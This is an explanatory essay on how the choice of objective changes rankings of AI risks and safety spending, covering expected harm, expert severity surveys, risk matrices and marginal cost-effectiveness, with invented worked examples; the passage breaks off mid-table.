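# Choosing objectives for ranking AI risks, deployment settings and safety spending

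## What is being ranked and why an objective comes first

Prioritising AI risk means deciding which harms from artificial intelligence should get money, staff, research or regulation before the others. Some harms, such as fraud, privacy violations and bad medical advice, already happen every day. Others, such as the failure of a power grid or the loss of human control over an advanced AI system, would be far larger, and their probability is much harder to estimate. Governments, AI companies and charitable foundations have to make these decisions. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups asked experts to help by producing explicit rankings. The rankings differ, partly because the experts were answering different questions.

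The question "Which AI risk is most important?" has no answer until someone says what the ranking is for. A health ministry may want to know where AI will hurt the most people in its country over the next few years. A foundation with $10 million to give may want to know where its grant would prevent the most harm, which could be a smaller problem with a cheap remedy. Someone who fears a disaster from which society would not recover might accept more everyday harm to lower the chance of it. All of them could agree on every fact and still rank the risks differently.

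An objective is the quantity that a ranking is meant to help maximize or minimize. The international risk management guideline ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", as quoted in *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). Under that definition, nobody can state the size of a risk without first stating what they are trying to achieve.

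Environmental regulators argued about how to rank risks long before AI was a concern. The US Environmental Protection Agency's report *Reducing Risk* warned that society will face needlessly high risks if it spends limited resources on lower-priority problems at the expense of higher-priority ones. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't specify what makes a problem a high priority. If priority depends only on the size of the risk, the warning no longer follows, because a smaller risk with a cheap fix can be the better place to start. According to *Worst Things First?*, a book on the controversy over such rankings, government agencies typically lack an explicit method for setting their priorities.

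### Risk areas, deployment settings, interventions and research topics

A risk area is a class of harm from AI, such as fraud, cyberattack or misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). Most published rankings compare risk areas, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) does so using the judgments of 272 experts. A deployment setting is where and how people use AI, such as clinical advice or an AI company's internal research. One setting can contain several risk areas. A hospital's diagnostic assistant, for example, can give wrong advice, leak patient records or be hacked. A risk area can also span many settings. Fraud can happen through consumer chatbots, cloned voices on the telephone and company payment systems, so it could be the largest risk area even if no single setting contains much of it.

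The ranking also depends on how the categories are divided. Suppose "cyberattack" is at the top of a list, and an analyst splits that category into attacks by states and attacks by criminals. Each new category may rank below one that "cyberattack" used to outrank, even though the underlying risks have not changed.

Interventions are the things somebody could do about a risk: a law, a technical safeguard, an inspection programme. A comparison of costs and benefits needs a list of interventions, because a risk has a size but only an intervention has a cost to carry out. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists interventions for the security of AI systems, with one top ten for importance and another for cost-effectiveness. The list includes systems for sharing reports of security incidents, and tamper-resistant hardware to protect model weights, the learned numbers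 that make up a trained model. Neither top ten can be converted into a ranking of risk areas, because a system for sharing incident reports helps against theft, sabotage and misuse at once, and a very grave risk area may have no good intervention.

Research topics are narrower still, since research is only one way to reduce a harm. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) set out a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. They judge the science on child safety and image-based abuse to be comparatively mature. The remaining obstacles to protection are mainly limited standardisation and adoption, and safeguards that people can too easily remove. They still name research worth doing, such as measuring how often these harms occur. But a funder who assumed that research on a harm is as urgent as the harm itself would misread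 the problem, because research cannot itself bring about adoption.

A list may also leave something out on purpose. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts to rate subsets of 105 technical research topics and excluded governance and policy work. A new law might therefore do more than even the top-rated topic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. An older or simpler AI system could do a great deal of damage and still fall outside its scope.

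### What an objective must state

A usable objective must specify which harm and which people are counted, the period, the baseline, the budget and the decision-maker. "Reduce the harm from AI" specifies only the harm, and only vaguely.

The harm counted could be deaths, illness, money, lost privacy or damage to democratic institutions. Anyone who counts more than one of these needs an exchange rate between them, and often sets one without saying so. O'Brien and colleagues defined severe harm as the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact. If those two thresholds are equally bad, one death is equivalent to $100 million. For Saeri and colleagues, a catastrophe could mean more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which by the same reasoning implies $100,000 per death. Neither group meant to put a price on a life, but the choice of definition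 would greatly change how a risk that mostly costs money compares with one that mostly kills.

Even a ranking that counts only deaths requires choices about how to compare them. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, ask whether the deaths of 50 people in separate car accidents are equivalent to the deaths of 50 passengers in one plane crash. A ranking can also be based on something other than total harm. *AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes a method that ranks highest the categories of AI harm in which severe harm is most concentrated, so a category with a modest total can rank first.

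The next choice is whose harm counts. A ministry may count only its own citizens and a company only its customers, while a foundation may count everyone equally. Some methods give certain groups more weight. *AI Harmonics* includes an illustrative order of severity by who suffers the harm, with artists and content creators at the bottom and the general public at the top, and users can rearrange it. An analyst who put vulnerable groups first could get a different ranking from the same incidents.

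A time period is necessary because harms arrive at different speeds, and any harms or benefits that fall after the period ends count for nothing. O'Brien and colleagues asked what extra money could achieve in two years, and they acknowledge that this puts slower research at a disadvantage even where its eventual effect might be large. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences, and the consequences depend partly on how long a harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. This helps in choosing a type of response, such as rapid containment for an urgent but local harm. It does not produce a single ranking, because someone still has to decide whether an urgent local harm should rank above a slower, irreversible one.

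The baseline is the scenario against which one compares an action. It might be a world with no safeguards, one where today's safeguards stay as they are, or one where they keep improving. The choice of baseline can move a risk far up or down a ranking. Because rankings depend on the baseline, they also go out of date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* notes that better safeguards may allow some risks to return to routine management, while the spread of AI capabilities may cause risks that researchers had seen only in controlled tests to appear in the real world.

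A budget that would transform one problem may be too small to start on another. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues identified eight topics as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. All were either applied security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software, or attempts to understand in depth how models work. A small foundation has reason to avoid these topics, but a government that can spend fifty times as much over a decade does not. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting several years for these eight topics.

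Finally, the right measure can depend on who is making the decision. Kunreuther and Slovic give an example from American coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths fell steeply per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee. Both trends were possible because each miner was producing much more coal by the end. Deaths per ton is the natural measure for a government that needs a certain amount of coal, while a labour leader has more reason to look at deaths per employee.

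Decision-makers also differ in what they can do and in what would happen without their contribution (the counterfactual). If an AI company is going to repair a flaw next month anyway, a foundation that pays for the same repair today buys one month of protection, however dangerous the flaw is.

### The size of a problem and the value of the next dollar

Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. If an AI system has a 10% chance of causing 50 deaths and, separately, a 1% chance of causing 1,000, its expected harm is 5 plus 10, or 15 deaths. The 10 expected deaths from the second possibility are tail risk, the part of expected harm that comes from rare and very large outcomes. Some objectives include only outcomes above a catastrophe threshold, a stated level of harm beyond which an outcome counts as catastrophic. The most extreme case is an existential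 catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

Harm averted is the expected harm without an intervention minus the expected harm with it. Cost-effectiveness is harm averted divided by the intervention's cost. Marginal benefit is the harm averted by the next unit of money or effort, given what people are already spending.

These quantities are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely, as drinking water shows. Suppose a country would lose 10,000 people a year to unsafe water if it treated none of it, but loses 100 with its current treatment, which costs $1 billion a year. The remaining problem is 100 deaths a year, which would put water low on a list of the country's dangers. The treatment programme averts 9,900 deaths a year, which may make it one of the best things the government does. Spending another $10 million a year would avert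 one more death a year.

Each of these figures is right for some decision. The 9,900 deaths prevented matter when deciding whether to abolish water treatment, and the one death prevented matters when deciding whether to spend a new $10 million on it. The programme prevents an average of 9.9 deaths per million dollars, but the additional money would prevent only 0.1, so a funder who judged the next grant by the programme's past success would overestimate its effect about a hundredfold. A government could equally make the opposite error and cut the budget because few deaths remain, even though the budget is what keeps that number low.

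Two further terms help when nobody can estimate marginal benefit directly. Tractability is how far a given increase in effort would reduce a problem. This is close to the definition in *Tractability*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem already receives. According to *ITN framework*, another entry on the forum, Holden Karnofsky combined these two criteria with importance around 2013 in a method for GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The reasoning behind neglectedness is that the first people to work on a problem usually find the easiest gains. But *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an essay on the same forum, points out that there is less reason to expect falling returns in charitable work than in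 a commercial market, and that returns may even rise. A problem can also be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

### An invented example

The table below describes four deployment settings, using made-up figures to show the reasoning. The figures stay fixed, so any change in the order of the rows comes from the objective, not from a disagreement about the facts. Agents here are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.

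| Deployment setting | Deaths over five years | What the next $10 million does |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer assistants | 2,000 for certain | Removes 2% of the deaths |
| Clinical advice | 500 for certain | Removes 20% of the deaths |
| Software agents in critical infrastructure | A 3% chance of 100,000 | Removes 2% of that chance |
| Agents inside AI companies | A 0.1% chance of 10 million | Removes 0.5% of that chance |

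Harm is measured in deaths over five years, and every death counts equally. The baseline is a world in which present safeguards and spending continue, and the decision-maker is a funder who can add $10 million to any one of the four settings. Injuries, financial losses and damage to institutions are left out, though in reality they might be the main harm in some of these settings.

In the last two rows, the money reduces a probability by a percentage of its current value. For critical infrastructure, removing 2% of a 3% chance leaves a 2.94% chance, not 1%. For agents inside AI companies, the chance falls from 0.1% to 0.0995%. Nobody could observe changes this small within five years, whereas a hospital regulator could at least hope to see deaths from bad clinical advice fall from 500 to 400.

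## Ranking by expected harm

One way to rank the four settings in the invented example is by expected harm. If the possible outcomes in a setting cause harms h₁, h₂, … hₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ that add up to 1, then:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

The table below applies this formula to each setting.

| Deployment setting | Calculation | Expected deaths | Median deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
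| Agents inside AI companies | 0.1% × 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Software agents in critical infrastructure | 3% × 100,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Consumer assistants | 100% × 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Clinical advice | 100% × 500 | 500 | 500 |

Agents inside AI companies rank first, with 10,000 expected deaths over the five years. This can seem odd, because 10,000 deaths is not a possible outcome in that setting. There is a 99.9% chance that the agents kill nobody and a 0.1% chance that they kill 10 million people.

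The reason for counting this way is clearer from the point of view of the people at risk. Suppose company agents and consumer assistants endanger the same 10 million people, all equally exposed. Each person then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by the agents and a 1 in 5,000 chance of being killed by the assistants. Anyone who could remove only one danger would remove the agents. Adding up these chances across all 10 million people gives 10,000 and 2,000 expected deaths, as in the table. This argument works even if the gamble happens only once.

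Expected harms can also be added across settings, whether or not the disasters are connected. The total here is 15,500 expected deaths, about 65% of them from company agents.

The main weakness is that the top position depends on a probability nobody can measure well. If the true chance of the agent disaster were 0.02% instead of 0.1%, its expected harm would be 2,000 deaths, the same as for consumer assistants. Expected harm also treats 10,000 certain deaths as equal to a 0.1% chance of 10 million. Someone who thinks losing 10 million people at once is worse than losing the same number in separate accidents needs a different objective.

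### The median outcome

If every possible future were lined up from least to most harmful, each with a width equal to its probability, the median would be the one at the halfway point. Ranking by the median puts consumer assistants first, with 2,000 deaths, and clinical advice second, with 500. The other two settings tie at zero.

The median has some appeal for an official who wants to plan for a typical five years. There is about a 97% chance that neither disaster happens, in which case the four settings cause 2,500 deaths in total. The median also stays the same when somebody revises a guess about a very rare event, so it's harder to manipulate with an alarming number.

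That stability is a serious fault when rare events matter. The median for critical infrastructure would still be zero if the possible death toll were 100 million, or if the chance of disaster were 49%. Medians can also mislead when an analyst looks at risks one at a time. Suppose 100 power stations each have an independent 1% chance of an accident. The median number of accidents at each station is zero, so an analyst might dismiss every station, even though there is a 63% chance of at least one accident.

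The median outcome is different from the median expert's opinion. A panel can combine its members' estimates of expected harm by reporting the median, which stops one extreme answer from dominating, but the objective is still expected harm.

### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

There are no agreed probabilities for real AI risks, so the largest attempt to rank them by severity relied on expert judgment. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the other answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries. They gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November, and 214 completed all three rounds.

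Experts qualified if they had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Each expert rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems.

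For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The study defined the levels for ten kinds of harm. The table below shows three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
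| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

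According to MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, the experts had to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm at the highest level that applied. A risk that cost $200 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic. A risk that did severe harm of one kind would get the same rating as one that did severe harm of all ten kinds.

The main results are for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments continue what they are already doing but add no new measures aimed at AI. The experts also rated a scenario with additional mitigations. Under business as usual, these five risks had the highest average severity:

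| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, because deliberate disinformation was a separate category.

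The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference line and acknowledge that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. They describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, which nobody has calibrated against real-world frequencies.

The order within the top five is weak evidence because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, and a 17.5% chance of catastrophe falls inside all five intervals. Those intervals indicate how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they leave out how wrong such experts might be as a group, which is a large part of the uncertainty.

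### Why average severity is not expected harm

The mean severity in the table is the sum of each level's number multiplied by its probability. If an expert gave 20 points to minor harm, 40 to substantial, 20 to severe and 20 to catastrophic, the mean would be 3.4. The numbers from 1 to 5 are only labels for levels that differ enormously in size, so the mean does not measure expected harm, even though the formula looks similar.

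On this scale, consumer assistants and clinical advice in the invented example would both score 4, because 2,000 deaths and 500 deaths are both "severe". Critical infrastructure has a 97% chance of level 1 and a 3% chance of level 4, so it would score 1.09. Agents inside AI companies would score 1.004. Apart from the tie at the top, this ranking reverses the order by expected harm.

Severity levels form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distances between them, like finishing positions in a race. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on such a scale, although risk assessors routinely use both. Averaging severity levels treats every step between them as equal. Moving one percentage point of probability from level 1 to level 2 raises the mean by 0.01, as does moving one from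 level 4 to level 5. The first change adds no expected deaths, but if level 4 (severe) meant 10,000 deaths and level 5 (catastrophic) meant 1 million, the second would add 9,900.

Ranking the same five risks by their chance of catastrophe puts dangerous capabilities first, followed by weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, competitive dynamics and false information. Competitive dynamics falls from a tie for first place to fourth. Some risks outside the top five by mean severity also move up. Saeri and colleagues report that additional mitigations lower the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by 8 points to 9%, which implies roughly 17% without them. False information has a 12.8% chance, and its mean severity is higher only because the experts put more of its probability in the middle levels.

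The study's paper uses the mean to list the most severe risks, while its online dashboard, MIT's *Severity Rankings*, sorts by the catastrophic share unless the user switches to the mean.

The chance of catastrophe is closer to what someone worried about rare disasters needs, but it isn't expected harm either. It leaves out all harm below the catastrophic level. The catastrophic level also has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 1.1 million people and one that killed everybody would both count as a 5. Calculating expected harm would require estimates of the average harm within each level for each risk, which the experts did not give.

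### What the experts were most concerned about

The study also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that most concerned them over the same five years. They could choose any risk on the list, including those outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6%.

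Competitive dynamics and false information are both in the top five for mean severity but not in this top five. The two rankings differ even more for overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency. It ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity but 8th among top concerns.

Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations. Risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind more easily because they are prominent, or the experts may care about something that the severity scale doesn't measure. If overreliance ranks high because it is in the news, a funder should prefer the severity ranking. But that ranking leaves out a real harm if the experts are concerned about weakened friendships and lost independence, which don't fit any of the ten kinds of harm. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because each expert had to choose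 an objective when judging "concern".

### How far to trust the estimates

The experts were specialists in AI risk, but they didn't need a record of accurate forecasting, and some had volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people invited through trackable channels, 163 completed the survey. People who agree to answer questions about AI risk may be more worried about it than those who don't. Saeri and colleagues also cite evidence that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than proven forecasters do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths, so these estimates are hard to compare with the survey's.

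Different groups of people rated different risks, so if specialists in weapons are gloomier than specialists in toxic content, weapons will rank higher partly for that reason. Exaggeration would matter less for the ranking if it were uniform across risks. If every expert had doubled every probability of catastrophe, the order by that measure would be the same.

The severity levels may also be unequal across kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues say that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, although both count as catastrophic. If so, the ranking understates risks whose worst outcomes are political, such as power centralisation. The financial scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. After testing the survey, the researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion,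 because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they left the top of "severe" at $10 billion.

One expert on the panel asked whether harm meant all the harm involving AI or only the harm that AI adds. The answer can change a rating by a level. Suppose criminals use AI in frauds worth $120 billion but would have stolen $115 billion without it. The harm is catastrophic if the full $120 billion counts, but only severe if just the extra $5 billion does.

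The risk categories also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics causes much of its harm by making other risks worse. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's interview with him, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. The same deaths could therefore count towards both competitive dynamics and weapons. Counting them twice is acceptable if the aim is to find out how much harm each factor contributes to, but it means the results can't be added together.

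For this reason, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, warns readers against combining the probabilities. Adding the top five gives an 89.9% chance of at least one catastrophe, which would be correct only if no two of them could happen together. If the other four happened only alongside a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, the chance would be 21.5%. The experts' answers are compatible with anything between those figures.

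### Risk matrices

Most organisations don't have hundreds of experts to consult. Many use a risk matrix instead, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. An assessor rates a risk on each scale, for example as "unlikely" and "severe", and reads its priority from the cell where the two ratings meet. Risk matrices are common in fields from terrorism analysis to highway construction. The best-known criticism of them is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008).

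A risk matrix can put two risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells a case from Cox that compares two fuel leaks using a matrix from an American military standard. One leak releases an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other releases 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, so their priority depends on the size of a single spill. An ounce is "negligible" and 10 pounds is at least "marginal", so the small leak gets medium priority and the large one gets high priority. But over a week, the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the other.

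Cox also found that matrices can be worse than choosing at random when the more likely risks tend to be the less severe ones. In a made-up example, a matrix has only two ratings on each scale, with likelihood "high" above 50% and severity "high" above 500 deaths. A risk with two high ratings gets high priority, a risk with one gets medium priority, and a risk with none gets low priority.

| Risk | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Priority in the matrix | Expected deaths |
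|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small accident | 70% | 50 | Medium | 35 |
| Occasional larger accident | 40% | 350 | Low | 140 |
| Rare disaster | 5% | 700 | Medium | 35 |

The occasional accident has four times the expected deaths of either alternative, but the matrix gives it the lowest priority. Using the matrix to compare it with each alternative gives the wrong answer both times, which is worse than tossing a coin.

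Eight to Late (2009), a blog explaining Cox's argument, notes that this pattern is common in practice because many situations mix likely small harms with unlikely large ones. Chatbots, for example, make frequent and mostly minor errors, while the AI disasters that worry people most are rare.

Even a matrix with no outright errors may leave most comparisons unresolved. Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The ratings are also open to interpretation. Krisper gives an example from the car industry's safety standard, which separates situations that occur "a few times per year" from those that occur "once a month or more often". Something that happens six times a year could arguably go in either category. These choices can matter because moving a component down one safety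 grade can halve its development work.

The Delphi study avoids one of these problems by giving each expert 100 points to spread across five severity levels, so an expert rating a power-grid failure doesn't have to choose between the likely outcome and the worst one. But averaging the five levels afterwards brings back the problem with ordinal numbers. The study's website also plots its results in a matrix-like chart, MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot*, with expected severity on one axis and the likelihood of significant harm on the other. Because the chart plots exact points, very different risks don't end up in the same cell. However, its axes partly measure the same thing, since a risk's expected severity rises when significant harm becomes more likely.

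People who defend risk matrices usually don't claim that they give a full ranking. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first and which to set aside for now. *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) attributes part of the format's popularity to its apparent simplicity and transparency. A committee can fill in a matrix in an afternoon, and its members can see which ratings they disagree about. Cox himself recommends caution and a careful explanation of the judgments behind the ratings. Krisper would go further and replace matrices entirely with numerical ranges and probability distributions.

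The defence works better for choosing what to examine than for choosing what to ignore. If a matrix wrongly gives a risk high priority, somebody will study it and can discover the mistake, but a risk wrongly given low priority, like the occasional accident above, may never be examined again. An organisation could reduce this danger by roughly estimating the expected harm of each risk before setting it aside. That requires guesses, but so does calling a risk "unlikely", and other people can at least check a number.

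Some researchers are instead trying to fix risk matrices. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) presents a method for issuing public warnings at several levels, based on probabilistic forecasts of the severity of a hazard or its impact. The method is also meant to let forecasters evaluate the warnings objectively, which has been difficult with matrices. It would be harder to apply to AI catastrophes, because learning from past warnings requires events to compare them with.

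### What expected harm is useful for

Expected harm is a good measure of how large a problem is. A government can use it to compare AI fraud with other crime, and a hospital can use it to compare errors by a diagnostic assistant with errors by its doctors, provided that each comparison uses the same unit and period for both. A risk area with large expected harm is also worth investigating even if nobody has yet proposed a good remedy, because finding one would be valuable. Slattery presents the Delphi results as a guide to where to look, telling Burnham that they are "the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now".

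Ranking by expected harm also helps with monitoring. An organisation that repeats its estimates every year with the same definitions can see whether a problem is growing. It can also focus incident reporting where better data would change the estimates most.

The expected harm in a setting also limits how much harm an intervention there can prevent. In the invented example, no programme that affects only clinical advice can prevent more than 500 expected deaths over the five years, so an estimate of 600 must be wrong. For agents inside AI companies, the limit is 10,000 expected deaths. These limits don't show how much harm a real programme would prevent.

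For this reason, expected harm is a poor rule for dividing a budget. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000 advises organisations to prioritise risks by impact weighted by likelihood and allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. In the invented example, this rule would give about 65% of the money to agents inside AI companies, even if nobody knew how to spend it there. Cox similarly argues that the categories in risk matrices cannot be the basis for allocating resources effectively.

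Saeri and colleagues accept this limit on their own ranking. They did not ask which mitigations would work or how much they would cost, and they write that their priorities rest on "perceived danger, not on a cost-benefit analysis of addressing each risk". They note that a catastrophic risk with no effective remedy may call for a different response, such as restricting where companies deploy AI, than a moderate risk that is easy to fix.

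## Ranking by the benefit of the next dollar

A funder with $10 million to spend needs to know how much harm the money would avert in each setting. In the invented example, this is the setting's expected harm multiplied by the share of that harm the money would remove.

| Deployment setting | Expected deaths | Share removed by the next $10 million | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical advice | 500 | 20% | 100 |
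| Software agents in critical infrastructure | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| Agents inside AI companies | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| Consumer assistants | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |

When ranked by the benefit of the next dollar, clinical advice moves from last place to first. Its expected harm is one-twentieth that of agents inside AI companies, but the same grant removes forty times as large a share of that harm, so it prevents twice as many deaths.

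This order depends heavily on the percentages in the third column, and a difference too small for anyone to observe could change it. If $10 million could remove slightly more than 1% of the chance of the agent disaster, instead of 0.5%, agents inside AI companies would come first.

The value of a grant can also depend on when advanced AI arrives. A project abstract hosted by the Future of Life Institute describes a planned model of the marginal cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. The researchers expected direct safety work to be the better choice if human-level AI comes soon, and theoretical work and capacity building to matter more if it is distant. A funder who doesn't know which will happen has to estimate the benefit in each case and weight it by that case's probability.

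### Dividing a larger budget

A ranking for the next $10 million is not enough to plan how to spend $40 million, because the first grants in an area usually pay for the easiest improvements. For example, each further $10 million in a setting might avert half as many deaths as the $10 million before it.

| Deployment setting | First $10 million | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical advice | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
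| Critical infrastructure | 60 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Agents inside AI companies | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Consumer assistants | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

A funder with $40 million should choose the four $10 million grants in the table that avert the most deaths (100, 60, 50 and 50). This puts $20 million into clinical advice and $10 million each into critical infrastructure and agents inside AI companies, averting 260 deaths in total. Moving any $10 million elsewhere would reduce the total, because every grant in the plan averts at least 50 deaths and the best option outside it averts 40.

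The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let x₁ be the amount spent on area 1 and f₁(x₁) the harm that this spending averts, and so on for the other areas. The slope f₁′(x₁) is then the harm averted by the last dollar in area 1. If the last dollar does more good in area 2 than in area 1, moving a dollar from area 1 to area 2 averts more harm, so the plan was not the best one. No such improvement remains when

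f₁′(x₁) = f₂′(x₂) = … = λ

for every area that receives money. Areas that receive nothing are those where even the first dollar would avert no more than λ. With diminishing returns and money that can go anywhere in any amount, a plan that meets this condition averts the most harm possible. In the example, the last grants avert 50, 60 and 50 deaths, which are only roughly equal because the money comes in units of $10 million.

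The number λ is also the harm that one more dollar of budget would avert, so anyone asking for a larger budget can use it. Here, another $10 million would go to consumer assistants and avert 40 deaths.

The next table compares this plan with three simpler ways of spending the $40 million.

| Plan | Clinical | Infrastructure | AI companies | Consumer | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By marginal benefit | $20m | $10m | $10m | $0 | 260 |
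| Equal shares | $10m | $10m | $10m | $10m | 250 |
| In proportion to expected harm | $0 | $10m | $30m | $0 | 147.5 |
| All on the largest risk | $0 | $0 | $40m | $0 | 93.75 |

An exactly proportional split would give agents inside AI companies $25.8 million, critical infrastructure $7.7 million, consumer assistants $5.2 million and clinical advice $1.3 million. The table rounds these to whole units of $10 million while keeping the total at $40 million. Without the rounding, the proportional plan would avert about 162 deaths, assuming that a fraction of a grant yields the same fraction of its benefit.

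A funder who knew nothing about the four settings and split the money evenly would avert far more deaths than one who knew the expected harm in each setting and divided the money according to it. This is partly because returns in this example fall so fast that concentrating money is wasteful. If each further $10 million did 90% as much good as the one before, the best plan would put all $40 million into clinical advice and avert 344 deaths, while equal shares would avert 250.

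### When proportional spending makes sense

In the example, the proportional rule that Saeri and colleagues attribute to ISO 31000 averts 112.5 fewer deaths than the best plan.

The standard's guidance on choosing a response to a risk is closer to ranking by marginal benefit. ISO (2018) recommends balancing the potential benefits against the "costs, effort or disadvantages of implementation". After assessing a risk, an organisation may decide to do nothing further. If no treatment is available, it should record the risk and keep it under review. A rule that set budgets strictly in proportion to expected harm would give that untreatable risk a large budget whenever its expected harm was large. ISO reviewed and confirmed this version in 2023.

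There is a case in which proportional spending is exactly right. Suppose that every doubling of spending removes the same share of the harm, whatever the area. The benefit of the last dollar is then proportional to the area's expected harm divided by the amount spent there:

f′(x) = k × h ÷ x

Here h is the expected harm in an area, x is the spending on it, and k is a constant that describes how tractable the problem is. If k is the same everywhere, the last dollar does equal good in two areas only when h ÷ x is equal, which means spending is proportional to harm. An area with twice the expected harm should get twice the money.

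This result holds only if the problems are equally tractable, and the four settings are not. It also applies to everyone's spending combined. A small foundation that accepted the assumption should give to whichever areas have less than their proportional share of the total, rather than divide its own money in proportion to harm. It might end up giving everything to one area.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

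When nobody knows what the next $10 million would achieve, breaking the question into parts can help. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from an organisation that gives careers advice to people who want to do good, contains a quantified version of the importance, tractability and neglectedness method. Importance becomes "scale", the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability becomes "solvability", the fraction of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on how many resources already go towards the problem. The three multiply together:

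good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The percentage of the problem solved appears in one denominator and one numerator, so it cancels. The percentage increase in resources cancels in the same way, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

The table below applies this to the four settings. It adds invented figures for current spending.

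| Deployment setting | Current spending | Deaths averted per 1% solved | % solved per 1% more money | % increase from $10 million | Deaths averted by $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical advice | $100m | 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Critical infrastructure | $200m | 30 | 0.4 | 5 | 60 |
| Agents inside AI companies | $40m | 100 | 0.02 | 25 | 50 |
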